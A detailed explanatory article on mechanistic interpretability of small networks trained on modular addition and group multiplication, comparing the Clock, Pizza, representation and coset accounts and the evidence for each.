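# Competing accounts of the algorithms inside small trained networks: Clock and Pizza, representations and cosets

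## The two tasks, the networks trained on them, and how their weights are read

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover, from a trained neural network's weights and internal signals, the procedure that turns its inputs into its outputs. Large language models are too big for anyone to do this completely, so one line of work studies networks small enough to analyze in full, trained on tasks that mathematicians have long understood. Most of this work uses addition mod n or multiplication in a finite group. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) calls modular addition "a standard testbed for toy interpretability research", and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) counts both tasks among the field's central testbeds.

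The networks get the tasks right, but researchers disagree about how. For addition, the Clock account says that the network adds two angles, and the Pizza account says that it averages two points on a circle. For groups, one account, called GCR (group composition via representations), says that the network multiplies matrices, and another says that it tests which of several blocks, called cosets, its inputs fall into. It is not obvious in advance which of these accounts describe different algorithms and which describe the same algorithm in different terms.

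### The tasks

The sum of two numbers mod n is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by n. On a clock face n is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, and 10 + 3 = 1 mod 12. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and has to pick a + b mod n out of n candidates. Researchers favour prime values of n. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses 113, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 59.

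The network receives each number as a "one-hot" vector, a list of n entries with a single 1 in the place that stands for that number and zeros everywhere else. Nothing in this input marks 8 as the neighbour of 7, so if the numbers later turn up arranged on a circle inside the network, that arrangement came from training on the sums.

The other task replaces numbers with the elements of a group. A group is a set with a way of combining any two elements to get another element of the set, which may be one of the same two. The operation must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc). The set must also have an identity element e that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to n − 1 form a group under addition mod n, called the cyclic group Cₙ, with 0 as the identity and n − a as the inverse of a. In the group task, the network receives two elements a and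 b and has to name their product ab, so modular addition is one case of it. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) point out in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the addition mod 113 studied in earlier work is composition in C₁₁₃.

Their main example is S5, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the product of two rearrangements is the result of doing one after the other. In S5, ab and ba usually differ, whereas order never matters in addition. Chughtai and colleagues picked a permutation group partly because, by Cayley's theorem, every finite group has a copy inside some permutation group.

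Both tasks are small enough for a computer to run a network on every possible input. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums mod 113 and 120 × 120 = 14,400 products in S5. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports that checking an S5 network this way took 2.2 seconds on average. The right answers are known and a network's accuracy can be measured exactly, so the dispute is only about how the network computes its answers.

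### A group of six, worked through

S3, the permutations of three objects, is small enough to write out in full. Its six elements are the six ways of picking up an equilateral triangle and putting it back into its own outline. The triangle is centred at the origin, with corner 1 pointing right and corners 2 and 3 following anticlockwise. The element r is a third of a turn anticlockwise, and s is the flip that keeps corner 1 in place. A product gh means "do h first, then g".

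| Element | Corners 1, 2, 3 go to | Matrix (first row; second row) | Sum of the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1, 2, 3 | (1, 0); (0, 1) | 2 |
| r | 2, 3, 1 | (−1/2, −√3/2); (√3/2, −1/2) | −1 |
| r² | 3, 1, 2 | (−1/2, √3/2); (−√3/2, −1/2) | −1 |
| s | 1, 3, 2 | (1, 0); (0, −1) | 0 |
| rs | 2, 1, 3 | (−1/2, √3/2); (√3/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| r²s | 3, 2, 1 | (−1/2, −√3/2); (−√3/2, 1/2) | 0 |

Order matters even here. Flipping and then turning gives rs, which swaps corners 1 and 2. Turning and then flipping gives sr, which swaps corners 1 and 3 and so equals r²s.

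A subgroup is a subset that is a group in its own right. S3 has six of them: {e} alone, the three pairs {e, s}, {e, rs} and {e, r²s}, the rotations {e, r, r²}, and S3 itself. Multiply every element of a subgroup H by one fixed element g and the result is a coset, a left coset gH if g stands on the left and a right coset Hg if it stands on the right. Take H = {e, s}, the elements that keep corner 1 where it is:

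- Its left cosets are {e, s}, {r, rs} and {r², r²s}. They sort the group by where corner 1 ends up: at 1, at 2 or at 3.
- Its right cosets are {e, s}, {r, r²s} and {r², rs}. They sort the group by which corner ends up at position 1: corner 1, corner 3 or corner 2.

A subgroup's left cosets divide the group into non-overlapping blocks of equal size, and so do its right cosets. For the rotations {e, r, r²}, the left and right cosets coincide, with the rotations in one block and the flips in the other. A subgroup whose left and right cosets coincide is called normal. In S5 the only normal subgroups are {e}, S5 itself and A5, the 60 "even" permutations, which an even number of swaps can produce.

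(A warning for anyone who goes to the papers. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, state the same right-to-left rule for products, but their worked examples come out in the opposite order. What they label a left coset is a right coset by the rule above.)

Because the cosets of a subgroup split a group into equal blocks, the size of the subgroup must divide the size of the group. In addition mod 12, for example, {0, 3, 6, 9} is a subgroup, and its other cosets are {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}. In addition mod 113, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group, because 113 is prime. There are therefore no useful cosets on which to base an explanation of addition mod 113, at least in the strict sense of the word.

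The other family of explanations uses the matrices in the table. A representation assigns a matrix to every group element so that the matrix of r times the matrix of s is the matrix of rs. An irreducible representation, or irrep, cannot be split into smaller ones, meaning that no smaller nonzero subspace is mapped into itself by all the matrices. S3 has three irreps. The trivial one assigns 1 to everything, the sign irrep assigns +1 to rotations and −1 to flips, and the third consists of the 2 × 2 matrices in the table.

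S5 has seven irreps, of dimension 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The most common is the four-dimensional "standard" irrep, which comes from writing each permutation as a 5 × 5 matrix that shuffles five coordinates. Every such matrix fixes the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so that direction is a copy of the trivial irrep. The remaining four dimensions cannot be split further, and they form the standard irrep. The same construction with three objects gives the triangle matrices.

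The character of a representation at a group element is the trace of that element's matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, shown in the last column of the table. It is largest at the identity, where it equals the dimension, and no element with a different matrix reaches that value. For the triangle irrep, the character is 2 at the identity and 0 or −1 everywhere else. Since abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab, the character of abc⁻¹ can test whether c = ab, and the GCR account uses this test.

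The bottom-left entry of each matrix in the table is 0 for e and s, √3/2 for r and rs, and −√3/2 for r² and r²s, so it takes a different value on each left coset of {e, s}. If these six numbers appeared among the weights of a network trained on S3, one researcher could report an entry of the two-dimensional irrep, and another could report a label for where corner 1 goes. Both would be correct about the numbers, but they would probably give different explanations of what the rest of the network does with them.

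### Frequencies

For addition mod n, an irrep gives each number a the rotation by the angle 2πka/n, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers adds their angles, so the rotation for a + b is the product of the rotations for a and b. As a runs from 0 to n − 1, the rotation goes round the circle k times. Frequencies k and n − k differ only in the direction of rotation, so for n = 113 there are 56 distinct nonzero frequencies. The character of the irrep at frequency k is 2cos(2πka/n), which peaks at a = 0.

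The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a list of n numbers f(0), …, f(n − 1) contains. Its usual form computes, for each k, the sum over t of f(t)·e^(−2πikt/n), where i is the square root of −1. A list of 113 numbers can be written in exactly one way as a mixture of one constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines (1 + 56 + 56 = 113). Lists of random numbers spread over all the frequencies. If a list of weights from a trained network contains only a few frequencies, researchers call it sparse in the Fourier basis and take this as a sign that training put structure there.

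The same decomposition works for any finite group, with irreps in place of frequencies. The seven irreps of S5 have 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 matrix entries between them, as many as there are permutations, and any list of 120 numbers, one per permutation, can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of those entries. Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. both used this decomposition but disagree about what its results mean.

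### The networks

Nearly all the work uses one of two network designs. The one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues takes three symbols as input, "a b =", and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. An embedding, or learned table, turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then add weighted mixes of the vectors for a and b to the vector at the equals sign, with weights that depend on the inputs. The result goes to 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A final matrix turns the neurons' outputs into 113 logits, one score per possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. Another path bypasses the neurons, but Nanda and colleagues found that removing it left accuracy unchanged, so they treated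 the logits as coming directly from the neurons.

The group papers mostly use something simpler, with no attention at all. Chughtai and colleagues gave a and b separate embeddings of 256 numbers each, since in S5 the left factor and the right factor play different roles, and fed both into one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. The embedding tables and the matrix after them have no nonlinearity in between, so one can multiply them together once and forget the separate pieces. Wu and colleagues then write the whole network in a single line. In slightly simpler letters it is

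logit(c) = β(c) + Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · ReLU( lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b) ).

Neuron i consists of three lists of 120 numbers: lᵢ for the left input, rᵢ for the right input, and uᵢ for its effect on each answer. The sum lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b) is the neuron's pre-activation. The 128 neurons have 46,080 numbers in total, and the network's only other parameters are the bias, a list β. Most of the dispute over groups is about what kinds of lists lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ are, and how the 128 triples combine.

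Versions of this network for modular addition often use one embedding for both inputs, which loses nothing because a + b = b + a. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a shared embedding and calls the network "two-layer" because it counts layers of weights, while the group papers count layers of neurons.

### Training, and the late jump

Training starts from random weights. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the loss is higher when the right answer gets less probability. An optimizer adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so weights stay large only where the updates that reduce the loss keep offsetting the decay.

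Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs and kept the rest for testing. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100 percent while accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low, as one would expect if the network had memorized its examples. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs also rose to nearly 100 percent. Power, Burda and colleagues had reported this effect in *Grokking* (2022), which gave it its name. They also found that networks trained on smaller training sets needed more optimization before accuracy on the unseen pairs rose. An explainer by Google PAIR, a research group at Google, calls modular addition "essentially the fruit fly of grokking", meaning a standard example for studying it.

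The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any pressure in training towards simpler or smaller weights). For S5, Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40 percent of the table for 250,000 passes. Stander and colleagues analysed only networks that had fully grokked, reasoning that these have often shed the remnants of memorization and are easier to read. That is a sensible choice, but it means that the accounts describe the end of training and may not hold halfway through.

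### Four kinds of evidence

Everyone agrees on the answers, so an account of the mechanism needs other evidence. This evidence comes in four kinds, which vary in strength.

Researchers can get some evidence from the weights alone, without running the network on any inputs. For example, they can apply a Fourier transform to each column of the embedding table, which has 113 rows and 128 columns. This may show that the table is made up almost entirely of a few frequencies, but it doesn't show what the later layers do with them.

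One can get evidence from activations by running the network on all 12,769 pairs and recording each neuron's output. This gives a 113 × 113 table of values for each neuron, and one can look for a formula that reproduces it. The fit is usually measured by the fraction of variance explained, which is the share of the variation in the table that the formula captures. A high fraction shows that some quantity is present in the neurons, but later layers may not use it.

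Output evidence consists only of the logits, 113 for each pair and 1,442,897 in all. Chughtai and colleagues call this black-box evidence, because collecting it doesn't require looking inside the network, and they call the rest white-box. Outputs are useful for ruling out accounts that predict different logits. For example, the Clock and Pizza accounts predict different patterns of logits, and Zhong and colleagues used the difference to tell networks apart. Outputs are weaker evidence that an account is correct, since two different mechanisms can produce the same logits.

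Interventions change the network and check whether its performance drops or holds steady as the account predicts. The most common is ablation, which deletes a component and measures how much performance drops. Stander and colleagues also swapped the left and right embeddings and, in a separate test, replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. They reasoned that examining weights and activations only reveals patterns that accompany correct answers, and that more than one theory can fit such a pattern.

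In this scheme, gradients fall somewhere between output evidence and an intervention. Zhong and colleagues computed how much each logit would change in response to a tiny change in the embedding of a or of b. This calculation needs the weights, but it describes how the outputs respond.

### Three meanings of "the same network"

Researchers in this literature use "the same model" for quite different situations, and whether two accounts conflict depends on which situation applies.

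Two accounts sometimes describe different networks trained on the same task, so they can differ without contradicting each other. Zhong and colleagues trained two designs on addition mod 59. Model B was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In Model A they replaced the attention weights with constants, which makes it equivalent to a plain ReLU network. Both reached perfect accuracy, but the evidence suggested that they computed the answer differently.

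Some studies use the same architecture, training fraction and optimizer settings but start their networks from different random initializations. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in initialization, and the networks ended up using different irreps, and different numbers of them. Stander and colleagues write that the earlier team "studied the exact same model and setting", but they trained their own networks from new initializations, 128 on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. Each team could therefore in principle be right about its own networks. Because Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5, chance differences in initialization are unlikely to explain the disagreement, but only a second analysis of the same trained weights can rule this out.

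Nanda and colleagues put their trained weights online, so other researchers can analyze the same networks. Wu and colleagues trained 100 new S5 networks and tested both the coset account and their own account on each one. In every network they examined, they found both the neuron pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had reported and the one that Stander and colleagues had reported.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer trained to multiply mod 113. The Fourier transform used for addition spreads the network's embedding over many frequencies, so the embedding seems to have little structure. But the nonzero numbers mod 113 also form a group under multiplication, and the same embedding is sparse under that group's Fourier transform.

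## The Clock account of modular addition

Nanda and colleagues produced the first detailed analysis of a modular-addition network, which later researchers have mostly built on or disputed. They trained their one-layer transformer on sums mod 113 for 40,000 epochs and analyzed one trained network. They concluded that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. They called this procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) had already published an informal write-up of the same network, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which includes some details that the paper leaves out.

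### The algorithm

For a frequency k, write w for 2πk/113, so that wa is the angle of the number a on that frequency's circle. The network holds the coordinates of the point at that angle, cos wa and sin wa, and not the angle itself. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

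(The paper misprints the cosine identity, with cos wa where cos wb should stand.) Nanda and colleagues assign each step of the calculation to a part of the network:

1. The embedding table turns a and b into their sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the ReLU neurons multiply these numbers together, which gives cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b).
3. The matrix that leads from the neurons to the logits, called W_L, gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc. By another identity, this equals cos w(a+b−c).
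4. The same matrix adds up the scores from the different frequencies, each with its own weight α, so that logit(c) ≈ Σ α cos w(a+b−c).

Most of this is easy for a network. The embedding table can store any function of a, including sines. For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers, so the last matrix can store them as weights. Only the multiplication needs a nonlinearity.

To compute 10 + 3 mod 12 with frequency 1, the Clock algorithm places each number n at an angle of 30n°. The number 10 sits at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 sits at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 · 0 − (−0.866) · 1 = 0.866 and a sine of (−0.866) · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) lies at 30°, the position of 1. The angles add up to 390°, but sines and cosines repeat every 360°, so the reduction mod 12 needs no separate step. The score of each candidate answer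 c is cos(30° · (1 − c)). The right answer, 1, scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.866, and the opposite number, 7, scores −1.

### Why the network uses several frequencies

In this example, the right answer's logit is 0.134 higher than the next highest. With 113 numbers on the circle, the gap between the right answer and its neighbour shrinks to 1 − cos(360°/113), or about 0.0015. A different frequency does not help, because 113 is prime, so every frequency puts the numbers at the same 113 points in a different order and some wrong answer is always next to the right one. The network could multiply all its logits by a large number to widen the gap, but that takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

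The wrong answers that score close to the right one differ between frequencies, so adding the scores across frequencies helps separate the right answer from the others. The table gives the scores mod 12 for three frequencies, by how far c is from the right answer.

| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
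| Frequency 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Frequency 3 alone cannot separate the right answer from the numbers four places away, but it is needed in the sum, where the margin rises from 0.134 to 3.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, a wrong answer eight places from the right one scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, scores about 2.6. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that if the frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed for a comfortable margin grows only like the logarithm of n. The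 number of frequencies in the networks they trained closely followed a logarithmic curve.

### Evidence from the weights alone

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding table. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had a noticeable magnitude. Five are the "key frequencies" listed above. The sixth, 31, plays no significant part later in the network, and Nanda and Lieberum did not know why it was there.

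Ten waves in c, a cosine and a sine at each key frequency, reproduce the matrix W_L with an error below 0.55 percent of its size. This is the strongest result from the weights alone, and it nearly settles the last two steps of the algorithm, because the neurons can affect the logits only through a mixture of those waves. The Clock account depends on how much of each wave the network uses for a given a and b, which W_L does not determine.

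### Evidence from activations and logits

Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every pair of inputs. Each of the ten waves has its own weighted sum of the 512 neurons, which sets how much of that wave goes into the logits. If the network runs the Clock, the sum for cos wc should be a multiple of cos w(a+b), and the sum for sin wc should be a multiple of sin w(a+b). These single terms explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance in the ten sums. For frequency 41, the fitted coefficients of cos wa · cos wb and sin wa · sin wb were 44.8 and −44.8, equal and opposite as the identity for cos w(a+b) requires. For frequency 52 they were 60.5 and −65.5, which are close to equal and opposite but not exactly so.

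They also fitted each neuron's output with a formula that combines a constant, the sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency, and the products of these. The formula explained more than 85 percent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. Neurons that share a frequency contribute almost exclusively to that frequency in the logits. For instance, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 contribute almost nothing but cos wc and sin wc at frequency 14. The network thus runs five nearly separate calculations in parallel and adds up the results.

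With five fitted weights, the formula in step 4 explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, reran the published network and confirmed that it gets every pair right. After centring the logits for each pair, they found that the five frequencies explain 96.9 percent of the variance. These results leave little doubt about what the network outputs, but they do not show how it computes those outputs.

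### Evidence from ablations

Nanda and colleagues then made changes to the network and measured the loss after each one. For comparison, a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b) parts of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
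| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that W_L reads | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |

Deleting any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm.

Several of these changes improve the loss, which suggests that the deleted parts were noise. The size of the improvement matters little, because at a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ the network already gives the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998. The last row matters more, since it shows that the network has no other way to get the answer. The test with the replaced neurons is weaker than it looks, because the formulas came from the neurons' own recorded outputs. It shows that the 433 fits miss nothing important, but not how the neurons produce those outputs.

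Four other networks that differed only in their random initialization gave similar results on the same tests. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting everything else lowered it. The cosine formula fits less well in some other setups. In a network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, it explained only 63.9 percent of the variance in the logits, although the network was almost perfectly accurate. In networks trained with light dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) instead of weight decay, it explained 71 to 74 percent, and the embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis.

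Nanda and colleagues also used the ablations to track the algorithm as it formed. A network that memorizes spreads its answers over all frequencies, so deleting five of them should do little damage, whereas a network that runs the Clock should fail. During the first 1,400 passes, the deletion did little damage on the training pairs. From 1,400 to 9,400, the damage grew steadily while the loss on unseen pairs stayed high. That loss dropped only between 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers. The network had therefore built most of the mechanism before its accuracy suddenly jumped.

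### How the network multiplies

The multiplication in step 2 is the least secure part of the account. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products are present in the neurons, but they only partly explained how the network computes them.

Attention is an obvious place to look. A head's weights depend on a and b, and so do the vectors that it averages, so its output contains products. In every head, the weight on a is close to 0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) plus a similar term in sines, a formula that explains 97.9 to 99.1 percent of its variance. Ignore the sines and suppose that the vectors carry cos wa and cos wb. The average then works out as

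½(cos wa + cos wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)²,

and the square contains the product cos wa · cos wb, along with the squares of each cosine, which the algorithm has no use for.

Only two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two follow frequency 42 with opposite signs, so their products cancel and in effect they just amplify the embeddings. Attention provides no products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the ReLU neurons compute them.

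Nanda and Lieberum admitted that they found this use of the ReLU very surprising. As a partial explanation they offered a numerical approximation:

ReLU(0.5 + cos wa + cos wb) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos wa + 0.695 cos wb + 0.43 cos wa · cos wb.

A ReLU that receives a plain sum therefore outputs a product mixed with other terms. In one example neuron, the coefficients of cos wa · cos wb and sin wa · sin wb are −10 and 38, where cos w(a+b) alone would need equal and opposite numbers. The separate sines and cosines of a and b have coefficients of −39 and −76. These unwanted terms cancel only when W_L adds up many neurons. Nanda and Lieberum measured the cancellation but did not derive it from the weights, and they called the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted". McCracken and colleagues list this as something the original work left unexplained. They found that the input to a first-layer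 neuron's ReLU is close to one cosine in a plus one cosine in b, with no product.

Fuentes and colleagues tested how closely the trained network approximates multiplication. They replaced the embeddings of a and b with points they could move continuously, and measured how the network's output at the same frequency responded to a tiny shift in a. Exact multiplication by a fixed complex number only rotates and scales, so it turns a tiny circle into another circle. The network turned tiny circles into ellipses, with a typical ratio of long to short axis between 1.9 and 2.6, depending on the frequency. It also produced mirror images at 1.3 percent of the tested points for frequency 14 and 21.5 percent for frequency 42. The neurons have therefore not learned multiplication as a general operation. As Fuentes and colleagues point out, this does not refute the Clock. The algorithm needs the right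 products only for 113 points on a circle, and some of the shifts they tried lead off the circle, where no real input goes.

### Circles in newer networks

Researchers have found the same ingredients in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a model that receives pictures of a and b and must draw one of their sum. The model's attention layer contains the separate sines and cosines, and its feed-forward layer contains their products. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, trained a plain ReLU network on addition mod 97 and found that the embeddings and output weights lie on circles.

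Circular embeddings are weak evidence for the Clock, though. Tan and colleagues describe the hidden layer of their network as a sum of the two embeddings. The sum of two points at the same distance from the centre lies at the angle halfway between them, (wa + wb)/2, so a network can reach that angle without multiplying anything.

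## The Pizza account of modular addition

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported networks that add numbers by way of this halfway angle. Their main comparison, on addition mod 59, is between Model B, the ordinary transformer, and Model A, whose constant attention only adds the vectors for a and b and passes the sum to 512 ReLU neurons. Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model B runs the Clock and that Model A runs a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza. (The opening sentence of their fourth section swaps the two labels, but all their measurements fit Model A as the Pizza.)

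Each network received only the symbols a and b and gave its answer at the position of b. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80 percent of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 epochs with a weight decay of 2, and discarded any network that got a held-out pair wrong.

### From a midpoint to an answer

The Clock multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b, which is hard for Model A's neurons because they receive only sums. The Pizza uses sums and absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

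The Clock and Pizza algorithms start from the same embedding, which places a at angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/59 for some frequency k. The Pizza algorithm then takes three steps.

1. The network averages the two points. By the school identities for adding cosines and sines, the midpoint is cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)). The part in brackets is a point on the circle at half the summed angle. The number in front depends only on the difference between a and b, and it sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre.

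2. The neurons double the angle. The direction of the midpoint is only half the angle that the network needs, and it can also point the wrong way, because a negative number in front moves the midpoint to the opposite side of the centre. Doubling solves both problems, since two directions 180° apart become the same direction when doubled. Zhong and colleagues do this with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is never off by more than 0.17. With t = w(a+b)/2, the size of the midpoint's first coordinate minus the size of its second is roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b). The same subtraction on axes turned by 45° gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · sin w(a+b).

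3. The last matrix multiplies these two numbers by cos wc and sin wc and adds the results, which gives

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

The Clock's logit is cos w(a+b−c), so the Pizza's logit differs only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The Pizza is named for the arrangement of the midpoints. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into thin slices, with two opposite slices for each answer.

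Trained networks spread step 2 over dozens of neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the combined output of these neurons approximates an integral.

The sums 10 + 3 and 1 + 0, which both equal 1 mod 12, show the effect of the extra factor. At frequency 1, the angles for 10 and 3 are 300° and 90°, while those for 1 and 0 are 30° and 0°.

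| Pair | Midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction | Direction doubled | Logit of answer 1 | Lead over the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | (0.250, 0.067) | 0.259 | 15° | 30° | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 1 + 0 | (0.933, 0.250) | 0.966 | 15° | 30° | 0.966 | 0.129 |

For 10 + 3, half the summed angle is 195° and the factor in front is cos 105° = −0.259. The minus sign turns 195° into 15°, so the midpoint lies in the same direction as the midpoint for 1 + 0, and doubling the angle gives 30°, the position of 1. With the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| in place of exact doubling, the direction is about 27°, which is still closest to 1. The Clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 for both pairs. The Pizza also gets both right, but its margin for 10 + 3 is about a quarter of its margin for 1 + 0.

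### Opposite points and extra circles

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint's direction can't distinguish the two sums. With 59 points on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of the worst pairs are only 0.027 of the radius from the centre, so a little noise in the network can change the answer.

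A second circle helps because two numbers are rarely near-opposite on both circles. Model A has three main circles, at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table gives the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| for the differences a−b that make it smallest on each circle.

| Difference between a and b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
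| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

In every row, at least one circle still gives a usable signal. At a difference of 10, though, nearly all of that signal comes from frequency 17, and a single frequency separates the right answer from its neighbour on the circle by only a small margin.

Zhong and colleagues also found a more specific fix. Each main circle in Model A comes with an "accompanying" circle at twice its frequency. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between two points, so points that were 180° apart coincide. The midpoint on the accompanying circle is cos w(a−b) times the point at the full summed angle w(a+b), so the network doesn't need to double the angle. It subtracts this signal, which adds −cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c) to the logit. For points opposite each other on the main circle, −cos w(a−b) equals 1, so the accompanying circle supports the right answer most strongly when the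 main circle gives it no support.

In the example mod 12, the accompanying circle contributes 0.866 to the right answer for 10 + 3 and −0.866 for 1 + 0. If the network gives it a quarter of the main circle's weight, the logit of the right answer rises from 0.26 to 0.48 for 10 + 3 and falls from 0.97 to 0.75 for 1 + 0. The two logits are now closer together, so they depend less on the difference between the inputs.

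These extra circles matter little in the finished Model A. Alone they give 16.7 percent accuracy, and deleting them lowers the whole network's accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 percent. They matter more earlier in training. In a constant-attention network after 600 passes, deleting one such circle cut accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form early to cover the near-opposite pairs, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

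### Evidence from gradients and outputs

Zhong and colleagues turned the contrast between Models A and B into two measurements. The first is gradient symmetricity. For a given a, b and c, they computed the gradient of the logit for c with respect to the embedding of a and with respect to the embedding of b. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the embedding raises the logit fastest. They took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, and averaged it over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

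Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between an output logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. In an exact Clock, the gradient for a points at the angle w(c−b) and the gradient for b at w(c−a), so their cosine similarity is cos w(a−b), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37 percent and Model B 33.36 percent.

Model A's score is weaker evidence than it looks, because constant attention adds the two embeddings before any neuron acts on them. This makes the gradients nearly equal whatever the network learns. The only asymmetry comes from a path that carries the embedding of b around the attention step. The score does show that Model A cannot multiply one embedding by the other as the Clock does, but that is predictable from the architecture. Model B's score is more informative, and it is well above an ideal Clock's score of zero.

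Distance irrelevance uses only the outputs. It is the standard deviation of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over the 59 values of a − b and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the logit depends only on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, and close to 1 if a − b doesn't matter. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treated values below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher ones as typical of the Clock. They used low distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza when the two measurements disagreed, and high gradient symmetricity only to rule out the Clock.

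### Evidence from interventions and weights

Zhong and colleagues tested circles one at a time by rebuilding each embedding table from two of its principal components (the directions in which its rows vary most), which together hold one circle. They call this circle isolation. It is an intervention because the later layers stay unchanged and run on the reduced embeddings.

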